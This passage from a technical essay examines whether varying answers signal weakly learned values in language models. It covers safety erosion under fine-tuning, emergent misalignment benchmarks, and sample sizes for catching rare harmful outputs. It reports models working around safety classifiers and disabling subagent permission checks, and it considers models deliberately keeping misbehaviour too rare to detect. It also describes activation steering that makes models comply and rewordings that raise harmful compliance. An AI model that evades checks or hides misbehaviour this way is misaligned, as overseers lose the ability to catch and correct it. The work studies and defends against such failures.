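The data for a first direct test on values may already exist. Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran each of their 26 questions 30 times at temperature 1, both before and after the later training, but reported only average scores. Their records could show whether compassion declined most on the questions whose scores had varied most beforehand. With 26 questions and one model, only a strong relationship would be detectable.

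## Does sensitivity to sampling show that a value was weakly learned?

Since no study has tested directly whether the least stable values are lost first, the step from varying answers to a weakly learned value rests on an argument. Written out, it has four premises:

1. A well-learned value gives the model's favoured answer a large margin over its rival.
2. A large margin makes repeated samples agree.
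3. So if samples disagree more after fine-tuning, the margin has shrunk.
4. A smaller margin makes the value easier to undo.

### What a margin does to samples

Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with scores $z_a$ and $z_b$, and let the margin be $m = z_a - z_b$. Dividing the softmax formula through by its numerator gives the probability of answer $a$ at temperature $T$:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{e^{z_a/T}+e^{z_b/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

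Two independent samples disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. At a fixed temperature, this probability falls steadily as the margin grows, so a larger margin makes samples more likely to agree. The margin needed for a given level of agreement depends on the temperature. With a margin of 4, two samples agree 96% of the time at temperature 1 and 79% of the time at temperature 2.

Temperature sensitivity, the change in $p$ when the temperature changes, behaves differently:

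$$\frac{dp}{dT} = -\frac{m}{T^2}\,p(1-p)$$

At temperature 1 its size is $m\,p(1-p)$. This is zero for a tied pair, because a margin of zero divided by any temperature is still zero. It is also close to zero for a very large margin, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $m$ grows. Since $p$ rises with $m$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, the derivative of $m\,p(1-p)$ with respect to $m$ is $p(1-p)\,[1 + m(1-2p)]$. The peak is where this derivative is zero, at $m(2p-1) = 1$, which gives a margin of about 1.54 and a probability of about 0.82.

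| Margin | Probability of the favoured answer | Two samples disagree | Temperature sensitivity at $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 0.20 |
| 1.54 | 82% | 29% | 0.22 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 18% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 98% | 4% | 0.07 |

Samples disagree most at a margin of zero, where a small change in temperature has no effect. Answers with margins of 1 and 2.2 are equally sensitive to temperature, although samples disagree twice as often at a margin of 1. When temperature hardly matters, the model may strongly favor one answer or be equally likely to give either.

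Measured sensitivity also depends on which temperatures are compared. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers the favoured answer's probability from 1 to $p$, and this drop is largest for near-ties. With a margin of 0.1, the probability falls from 100% to 52%, but raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers it by less than one percentage point.

In Larsen's refusal tests, which model was more consistent depended on the sampling temperature. Qwen 3 changed its decision on more requests than Llama 3.1 at a temperature of 0.3 but on fewer at 1.0, because Llama's flip rate rose much faster with temperature. Neither result shows which model's refusals would be easier to remove through training.

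### Well-learned values with small margins

A well-learned value can have a small margin when the training data contain more than one view. If 70% of the answers in a dataset support a policy and 30% oppose it, the margin that fits the data best is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Two answers sampled from a model with that margin disagree 42% of the time. A model with a margin of 4 would answer more consistently, but it would have learned the data less well.

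Variation can also come from too much training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tracked open models during fine-tuning and found that they mastered the target task before they became broadly misaligned. In its main illustration, a model trained on insecure code gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions after 40 steps, but stopping at step 8 preserves the coding performance and avoids the misalignment. Occasional harmful answers at step 40 would therefore be a sign of too much training rather than too little.

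That example also shows the need to specify which value is supposed to be weak. The occasional harmful answers mean that the model's old harmlessness has a smaller margin than before, but they may also mean that a new, harmful tendency has a larger margin.

### Why samples might disagree more

Disagreement between samples depends on the size of the margin, not its sign. Suppose a model starts with a margin of 4 against the answer that a developer wants, and fine-tuning moves it to a margin of 1 in favour. Disagreement rises from 4% to 39%, even though the margin has moved five units in the intended direction. A second model whose margin falls from 4 in favour to 1 in favour shows the same rise. Readers can easily distinguish the two cases if the researcher reports how often each answer appeared before and after fine-tuning, but not if the researcher reports only an entropy or a flip rate.

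If the prompt, temperature and favoured answer stay the same, greater disagreement between two answers means a smaller margin, but this doesn't show that the value weakened. The table lists five rival explanations, with the original one in the last row.

| Explanation | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| All predictions have softened | Variation rises just as much on unrelated questions |
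| The question is ambiguous | People disagree about it too, and a more precise version gets steadier answers |
| The model learned a mixture of views | The shares of each answer match the training data and survive rewording |
| The model is incoherent | The shares change with irrelevant details, or answers on the same side contradict each other |
| The judge or the hardware adds noise | Identical answers get different labels, or answers at temperature zero change with the batch size |
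| The value's own margin shrank | Variation rises on questions about that value, in every wording, and much less elsewhere |

Lowering the sampling temperature can test for general softening, as can asking unrelated questions. Sampling probabilities depend only on the ratio $m/T$, so if fine-tuning halves every margin, halving the temperature restores every probability. For example, if margins of 4 and 2 become 2 and 1, sampling at temperature 0.5 gives the same probabilities as the original margins did at temperature 1. If fine-tuning instead subtracts 2 from both margins, they become 2 and 0, and no temperature can restore the second answer's original probability. This test would suit the insecure-code model that Giordani studied, because its token entropy rose on both harmless and harmful text. Answers of many tokens would follow the rule only roughly.

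*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from a description of the training data, uses a similar control. It counts a change as real only if fine-tuning shifts how often a model picks the misaligned option by a statistically significant amount, and by more than harmless fine-tuning shifts it in the same model. The second condition matters because almost any training moves these rates somewhat. The method draws 20 samples per question at temperature 1, which is a small sample for judging a single question. If a model is evenly split, chance alone can produce a difference of about 30 percentage points between two sets of 20.

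The most useful evidence on ambiguity comes from the experiment in which De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had Gemma models compare arguments that people had already rated. Before its training, the small model changed its preference with the order of the arguments in 35.1% of the pairs on which people were nearly split and 22.7% of those on which people had a strong preference. For a version with 31 billion parameters, the figures were 16.6% and 2.6%. Ambiguity could account for most of the larger model's reversals, since they nearly disappear when the better argument is clear. It can't account for the small model's reversals on clear pairs, which the team attributes to limited capacity. In Larsen's copyright requests, by contrast, the question itself seems unclear.

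A model that has learned a mixture of views and one that is incoherent can produce identical samples from one prompt. To tell them apart, one could train copies of a model on 70/30 and 90/10 mixes of the same two views. If the copies learned the mixtures, the share of samples expressing each view should track the training proportions and stay the same when the questions are reworded. An incoherent model's shares would change with the wording.

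The choice of judge can change the measured flip rate. For the same answers from Llama 3.1, Larsen found that 32% of requests flipped when a larger Llama model was the judge and 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku was. On the two models that both judges labelled, they agreed on 89.1% of the answers. Keeping only those answers cut the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this drop as judge error, because the filter also removes borderline answers that really did vary. But a study that used different judges before and after fine-tuning could find a loss of stability that never happened.

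### Is a smaller margin easier to undo?

There is a sense in which it must be. When later training changes the margin by a small amount $\Delta m$, the probability of the trained answer changes by

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta m$$

This is half the disagreement rate times the change in the margin. A small push therefore changes the probability of an evenly split answer about 14 times as much as that of an answer with a margin of 4. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a general version for text of any length. At every token, the same factor multiplies a term for how much training raises the scores of tokens that lead to aligned answers relative to tokens that lead to other answers.

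So disagreement between samples does measure something about fragility. What it leaves out is the size of the push, and a confident model can receive a larger one. Take the simplest case again, two answers with one score each, and train the model by SFT on the answer it disfavours. Each step lowers the margin in proportion to $p$, because the loss is greatest when the model is confidently on the other side. The number of small steps needed to bring the margin to zero is then proportional to

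$$m + 1 - e^{-m}$$

which is 4.98 for a margin of 4 and 1.63 for a margin of 1. The larger margin lasts three times as long, not four. Under identical later training, then, the premise holds, though the advantage of a large margin is smaller than it looks.

Later training is seldom identical in its effect on two values, or on the same value in two models. Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, starting from base models that had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training. They trained copies to answer a set of harmful requests safely, using four kinds of answer:

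- one fixed sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that";
- ten similar sentences, chosen at random;
- full safe answers written by another model, Qwen3-8B;
- the same safe answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic or technical.

They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or Alpaca's general instructions, and tracked the share of sampled answers that a judge considered safe. With both kinds of data, models first trained on narrower answers were losing safety faster than other models at the same safety rate. A model that always refuses in the same words has very low token entropy in its refusals, and in this experiment the most uniform training produced the least durable safety.

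The comparison has two weaknesses. Models with the same safety rate over many requests can have different margins on individual requests. The models trained on varied answers also started from a higher safety rate, so they had been through more of the later training by the time they fell to the matched level. Even so, this is the closest existing test of whether models with similar sampled behaviour lose a value at the same speed, and in this test they lost it at different speeds.

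More training on a value didn't protect it much either. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues varied how long they trained models on safe answers before switching to unsafe ones. Safety fell back rapidly to its starting level in every case. The same thing happened in reverse when they made models broadly misaligned and then trained them on harmless advice.

Yet the longer training still had a measurable effect after the safe behaviour was lost. The team picked checkpoints where the safety rate had returned to within half a percentage point of its starting value, and measured the average log-probability per token that Gemma gave to the original safe answers. In one run, this was −1.376 for the model that had not been trained on those answers, and −1.152 and −1.041 for models that had trained on them for 128 and 1,024 steps before losing the behaviour. The last figure means that each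 token was on average about 1.4 times as probable as in the model not trained on the answers. When the team trained these models on the safe answers again, those with more earlier training recovered faster.

Sampling the answers and scoring them as safe or unsafe would have shown no difference between these checkpoints. The retraining used the same collection of safe answers as the original training, so the trace may consist more of those answers' wording and style than of any disposition to be safe. Retraining on safe answers by a different writer would help settle this.

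Seawell and colleagues' compassion experiment shows the same thing about later data. Both copies of their model started with the same weights, and so the same margins. Fine-tuning one copy on general instructions lowered its score on 24 of the 30 English questions and raised it on one. Fine-tuning the other on programming data lowered its score on 11 and raised it on 13. Initial stability might help predict which scores fell in each copy, but it can't explain why so many more fell in one copy than in the other.

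### Stable answers that are not robust

Even if all unstable values were weak, stable ones could be weak too. When a model is asked for a random number, its near-certain choice of 17 is stable but expresses no value. A more serious example is the Llama model that Dierking and colleagues trained toward one side of everyday cultural choices. It came to pick that side on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instructions, so its stability was closer to a reflex than to a considered position.

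Training on moral arguments made Gemma's verdicts steadier but no harder to sway, and made its comparisons of other people's arguments less consistent. On the pairs of arguments it judged consistently both before and after training, it matched the human ratings about equally often (82.4% before and 82.2% after). Those pairs are probably the easier ones, but the result is what one would expect if training had made the model's comparisons less consistent while leaving much of its judgment intact. A change in stability therefore need not reflect a change in the model's underlying judgment.

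*Beyond Refusals* (Borah, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) also gives some evidence that a value can weaken inside a model before its answers change. The researchers trained a preference-trained Llama-2 chat model further on ordinary conversations. Two scores for the quality and safety of its answers each fell by just 0.01, while the researchers' index of how distinctly the model's activations separate safe from unsafe material fell from 0.85 to 0.68. I would not put much weight on the index as a measure of values. Its safe prompts come largely from exam questions and its unsafe ones from collections of hateful or criminal requests, so it may partly measure the difference in topic. The researchers also did not test whether the lower index score made the model's safety easier to remove.

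### What it could mean for a model to acquire a value

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) lists three grounds on which moral philosophers have asked for consistency. Duty-based ethics requires like cases to be judged alike, consequentialism relies on a stable ordering of preferences, and virtue ethics relies on integrity of character. All three assume that moral commitments do not vary arbitrarily across equivalent situations. The paper treats whether an agent applies its framework consistently as a separate question from which framework it should have.

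That standard depends mostly on what counts as "arbitrarily" and "equivalent". A different random seed or a different order of two options gives no reason to change a moral verdict, but a new fact often does. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. If it kept suggesting beef, it would be more consistent but worse. A user's insistence, however, should not change an assistant's refusal to help with a weapon.

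Saying that a model has acquired a value could therefore mean several things, and it is better to test them separately than to let one stand in for the rest:

- Agreement across samples is sampling stability or, if the training target was a mixture, getting the same proportions of decisions each time. It is the cheapest test, and it measures the margin at one temperature and in one wording.
- Agreement across wordings is paraphrase consistency.
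- Agreement across contexts means that the value extends to new subjects, languages and kinds of task, and gives way only to considerations that ought to matter.
- Agreement across later training is durability, both on unrelated data and on data that conflict with the value. How quickly a lost value returns is a separate measurement.

The compassion studies offer encouraging evidence that a trained value can carry over to new contexts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on documents about animal welfare that never mentioned humans. It showed more compassion toward humans than a model trained on documents about urban density (p = 0.007), and the difference remained after general instruction training (p = 0.009). This is hard to explain as memorised sentences about animals. Seawell and colleagues also found that, when tested in other languages, the copy trained on programming kept its lead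 over the copy trained on general instructions, although all the later training was in English.

No case in the table has results for all four kinds of agreement:

| Case | Samples | Wordings | Contexts | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B picking a random number | same number 99% of the time | changes with the prompt format | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 trained toward one cultural side | not reported | carries over to free-form answers | holds on new topics, but too rigid under instructions | default mostly survives training to recognise both sides |
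| Gemma trained on moral arguments | not measured separately | steadier when options swap places | still sides with whoever tells the story | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 taught compassion for animals | not reported | not tested | extends to humans, with lower scores outside English | survives programming data, falls after general instructions |
| Base models taught to answer safely | compared at equal safety rates | not tested | not tested | lost faster after narrower training |

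Agreement between training runs is a further test, but it tests the dataset rather than any one model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found broad misalignment that was consistent across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, which undermines the claim that the data reliably teach misalignment. A single fine-tuned copy of one of the other ten models could still be thoroughly misaligned.

The hardest case for any definition is a model like Huang and colleagues' Gemma, which no longer behaves more safely than it did at the start but relearns safe behaviour faster. The value is gone for someone using that model today, although something useful remains for a developer about to train it again. Misalignment can also leave something behind after later training has apparently repaired it. In their experiments, a few steps on harmful data brought the misalignment back.

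## What this means for safety fine-tuning

Developers test a fine-tuned model on far fewer requests than its users will send, so a harmful answer that never appears in testing can still appear every day in use. The more samples developers test without seeing such an answer, the rarer it is likely to be.

### How many samples a test needs

If a model answers a request harmfully with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in $n$ independent samples is

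$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A failure with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples and a 95% chance in 300. TheTeX expression $(1-p)^n$ is the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ samples. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$, the highest failure rate compatible with zero failures at 95% confidence. After 300 samples without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 samples without a failure.

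| True failure rate | Seen at least once in 20 samples | Seen at least once in 300 samples | Expected failures in a million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 1 |

A developer needs more than one sample per request to sort requests reliably into "refused" and "answered". In Larsen's tests, relying on a single answer put 7.6% of requests in the wrong class. Detecting a change takes even more samples, about 2,300 from each model for an 80% chance of noticing that fine-tuning raised a failure rate from 1% to 2%.

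Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much small tests miss. They gave five instruct models 313 harmful requests, without adding text to defeat the safeguards. For each request, they compared one answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully at temperature zero | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
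|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge can inflate the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of the requests, even if the model refused every time. Olmo's figure was only 17.9%, so the judge can't be wrong that often on every model's refusals, but someone should read the flagged answers before relying on the higher figures.

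### Estimating rare failures

Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is impractical, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They subtract a model's average activations on safe examples from its average on unsafe ones, then add the difference to its activations as it writes, which makes it comply much more often. They sample from this altered model and correct for the change by multiplying each harmful answer's weight by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one.

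Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one, and their probabilities relative to one another are the same in both. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001. 500 samples from the original model would usually include no harmful answers.

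The estimates generally agreed with direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method works badly if the altered model's harmful answers differ from those the original would write, so the team blends the two models and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Direct sampling can check the estimates only down to probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Some published probabilities are far smaller, including one of about 5 in a trillion, and nobody has verified those.

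The wording of a request greatly affected whether a model would answer it. The model Grok-3 wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. Sampling the original 500 times would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing a failure, while sampling that paraphrase 20 times would have a 98% chance. A tester with a fixed number of samples should therefore usually spread them over many wordings.

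Searching for the worst wording does not measure how often a model fails. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure does not give its probability.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast the highest probability of a bad behaviour among a much larger number of requests. They estimate the probability $p$ that each test request produces the behaviour, then fit a line to the ten highest values of $-\ln(-\ln p)$ against the logarithm of how rare such requests are. On this line, $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of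 its value, so the forecast for the riskiest request is 0.2% in 10,000 and 1.7% in 100,000.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to show whether a problem is likely to appear, but not to establish a precise rate. The forecasts also depend on the test requests resembling the ones users will send.

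### What Anthropic's system cards report

Developers publish safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some rare behaviours, such as working around safety classifiers or launching subagents with permission checks disabled, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from internal use (fewer than 100 per million). Most completions probably involved no restriction to work around, so the rate among those that did may have been much higher.

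Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In July 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses and refused few benign requests. Reporting both rates is good practice, because a model that refuses everything would do well if tested only on harmful requests. Publishing the share of requests with at least one failure in 100 samples would also show whether a few requests account for most of the failures.

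Anthropic did repeat the interviews in its welfare assessment, and Mythos 5.1's ratings of its own sentiment were highly consistent across them. The card also has a section on whether the model can intentionally take an action very rarely. A model with that ability could keep its misbehaviour too rare for a few hundred samples to catch, which would make the sample-size calculation unreliable.

### A sound comparison before and after fine-tuning

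For a fair comparison, the developer should fine-tune at least three copies of the model with different seeds, and three matched controls on the same prompts with good answers. These six models and the starting model should all answer harmful and harmless requests in several wordings, at temperature zero and at the temperature users will get. With 100 requests, five wordings, 20 samples and two temperatures, the seven models would produce 140,000 answers, or 10,000 per model at each temperature. If a model has no failures in 10,000 answers, its average failure rate on those prompts is probably no higher than about 3 in 10,000.

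*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, from November 2026, uses part of this design in a benchmark called EMERGE. The team fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, and trained a matched control for each of the 104 model-dataset pairs. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 questions, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. They sampled ten answers to each free-form question at temperature 1.

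If a behaviour's rate goes from $r$ to $r'$, the score is the share of the possible increase that occurred:

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% and a rise from zero to 50% both score 0.5. Averaged over models and datasets, some of the scores were:

| Behaviour | Harmful data | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
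| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| Average of all eight | 0.233 | −0.023 |

The content of the answers caused most of the change, since the controls, which used ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts, had almost no effect on average. For deception, however, the controls improved on the starting model. About a fifth of the gap between 0.429 and −0.114 comes from good answers making models more honest, so comparing only the two fine-tuned versions would have overstated the damage.

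Ministral-3-14B scored 0.275 after training on secure code, which was meant to be a harmless control, while no other control scored above 0.090. The secure-code control is the only one that does not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. Some of the harm that insecure code seemed to do to this model may therefore have come from fine-tuning on code in general. Because there was only one training seed, the high score could also be due to chance.

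The average score of 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the least affected model, also needs careful interpretation, because the model may not have learned the training tasks. When the team trained it to hallucinate or to flatter users, those behaviours did not increase, at least on subjects absent from the training data. The adapters may have had little effect, because they changed the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. If the model didn't learn the tasks, its low score doesn't show whether learning them would be harmful.

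EMERGE also shows that a single score can miss changes in behaviour. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models scored an average of 0.00 on the usual eight-question test, although discrimination had risen by an average of 0.18 on the EMERGE scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

The benchmark used one seed, one temperature and one wording of each question. Ten samples per question are enough to estimate averages over hundreds of questions but too few to assess any one question reliably, since ten clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

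### Can activations replace samples?

The index that Borah and colleagues used to compare safe and unsafe activations, called the Alignment Quality Index, is meant to avoid sampling noise. It combines two standard measures of clustering. Let $n$ be the number of points, $d$ the distance between the centres of the two groups, and $W$ the sum of squared distances from each point to its own group's centre. For two groups of equal size, the measures are

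$$\mathrm{XBI} = \frac{W}{n d^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{CHI} = \frac{n d^2/4}{W}\,(n-2)$$

and the index is a weighted average of $1/\mathrm{XBI}$ and $\mathrm{CHI}$. They describe XBI as capturing local compactness and CHI as capturing global separation. With two equal groups, though, CHI is just $1/\mathrm{XBI}$ multiplied by $(n-2)/4$, so the two contain the same information. With 1,000 points CHI is about 250 times as large. Rescaling the scores can fix the difference in size, but it doesn't make the second measure add anything.

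The index also depends on the prompts. The same DPO-trained model scored 0.85 in the ordinary test and 0.40 on prompts designed to attack it. A drop after fine-tuning is therefore meaningful only if the prompts stay the same, and even then the difference in topic between the safe and unsafe prompts remains a problem.

When Borah and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, their index fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, while a rating of the answers fell from 0.82 to 0.42. They present the index's stability as robustness, but users receive the sampled answers, which got worse. Good separation also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since Cao and colleagues' probes could still identify harmful requests in models that had begun to comply with them.

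The index may be a quick way to flag where further testing is needed. Importance sampling seems a better use of activations, because it uses them to find rare answers and still estimates how often the original model would give those answers.

### Why a lower temperature is not a repair

Larsen recommends temperature zero for safety-critical uses because decisions were most stable at that setting. This is reasonable advice for someone running a finished model, but lowering the temperature doesn't strengthen the model's refusals.

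A model that complies with a harmful request 1% of the time at temperature 1 has a margin of 4.6 in favor of refusing. At temperature 0.5, the effective margin doubles to 9.2, and compliance falls to about 1 in 10,000. The weights haven't changed, so anyone who can set the temperature back to 1 can restore the 1% rate. Further training that shifts the margin by 4.6 toward compliance would still make the model equally likely to comply or refuse. A developer who tests only at the low temperature would probably miss how close the model is to that point.

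Lowering the temperature to zero also makes some failures happen every time. If a model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time at temperature 1, it complies 69% of the time at 0.5 and always at zero. This may be why failures persisted in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026). With 100 samples per prompt, the failure rate fell from 7.6% at temperature 1.0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 5.5% at zero, a total reduction of just over a quarter.

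In later tests, Broadwater drew 100 samples per prompt at temperature zero but only 20 at 0.8, reasoning that failures appear sooner when outputs are more random. That may be true, but 20 samples without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 14%. The extra samples would be more useful at 0.8, where repeated answers differ more.

Raising the temperature is no more reliable a way to restore lost variety. Verine and colleagues analyse this using precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible, and recall, the share of plausible outputs that the model covers. A higher temperature can at first increase recall by spreading probability over neglected good answers. But it also lets in nonsensical tokens, which accumulate over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, 90% of 100-token answers contain no errors, but at 1% only 37% do. Past some temperature, recall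 falls too.

Verine and colleagues change the training loss to favour recall. They modify several existing alternatives to cross-entropy that favour precision by giving more weight to examples the model already assigns a high probability. One of these, GOLD, multiplies each token's loss by the square root of its probability, so a token with probability 0.81 counts nine times as much as one with 0.01. The modified losses improved recall in most of the experiments, and the user can then lower the temperature to regain precision. This makes sense for stories or opinions, but a developer does not want a wider range of responses to requests for help with a weapon.

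### What each training remedy protects

Several methods limit what fine-tuning changes, but they protect different things:

| Method | What it protects | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty to the starting model | Firm decisions on the prompts used in training | Slows learning and preserves the starting model's faults |
| Broader or self-generated data | Refusals and general abilities | The model writing the data must already behave well |
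| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | The match between confidence and accuracy | Needs an answer key |
| Stance-distribution matching | A chosen mix of views | Someone must choose the mix, and a judge must score the answers |
| Maximising entropy above a quality floor | Variety among good answers | Relies on the reward to exclude bad ones |

The KL penalty protects refusals better than it protects a spread of views. Suppose the starting model complies with a harmful request in one of 10,000 samples, and fine-tuning raises this to half of samples. The KL divergence from the starting model is then 3.9 nats. If fine-tuning instead turns a 60/40 split on a contested question into unanimity for the majority view, the divergence is only $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats, so the penalty is about an eighth as large. The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training. A dataset of contract summaries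 contains no harmful requests, so the developer would have to add some for the penalty to protect refusals directly.

In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove that RLHF's optimal policy has the same form as the policy that stays as close as possible to the starting model while reaching a given average reward. That objective does not require varied answers. They propose maximising entropy instead, subject to the same average reward. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda r)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\lambda$ is set so that the average reward reaches the required level.

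If the starting model favours one of two equally good answers by 99 to 1, RLHF keeps that split, while the new method makes it 50/50. A compromise that retains a KL limit could give about 91/9. On MT-Bench, a set of general conversation questions, both the new method and the compromise gave more varied answers than standard preference training in all four models tested. Slocum and colleagues' remedy was less reliable, and in two Llama models it lowered quality below that of the starting model.

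Removing the starting model from the formula is risky for refusals. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer once in a million samples, and a flawed reward model scores that answer only slightly below a refusal, so that $\lambda$ times the gap is 2. In a choice between just those two answers, the new method would give the harmful one a probability of 12%, because it ignores how rarely the starting model gave that answer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the starting model helps or hurts depending on how good it was.

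None of the remedies in the table is guaranteed to work. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* summarises earlier work in which regularisation during training and safety constraints on LoRA reduced emergent misalignment but did not eliminate it.

### Firm refusals and a spread of views

A developer may want two opposite things from the same model. It should refuse a clearly harmful request every time, so the entropy of that decision should be close to zero. On a contested question, it may be better for the model to express a range of views. Limiting harmful answers to one in a million requires a margin of 13.8, whereas a 60/40 split has a margin of 0.41. Any setting that affects every answer will move both:

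| Temperature | Harmful answers | Majority view on the contested question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in a trillion | 69% |
| 1 | 1 in a million | 60% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 55% |

The training target therefore has to depend on the kind of request. For refusals, only the decision needs to be uniform. The wording can vary, and probably should, since Huang and colleagues' models lost safety faster after training on narrower answers. For contested questions, the developer can train the model to take different stances in different samples, or to give one consistent answer that sets out the main positions.

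A person or a classifier then has to decide which requests are contested. Copyright requests, which produced most of the instability in Larsen's tests, show that the boundary is unclear. If a classifier treats an opinion question as harmful, the user gets a needless refusal. The opposite mistake is much more serious, because a model trained toward an even target on a dangerous request will help in half of its samples.
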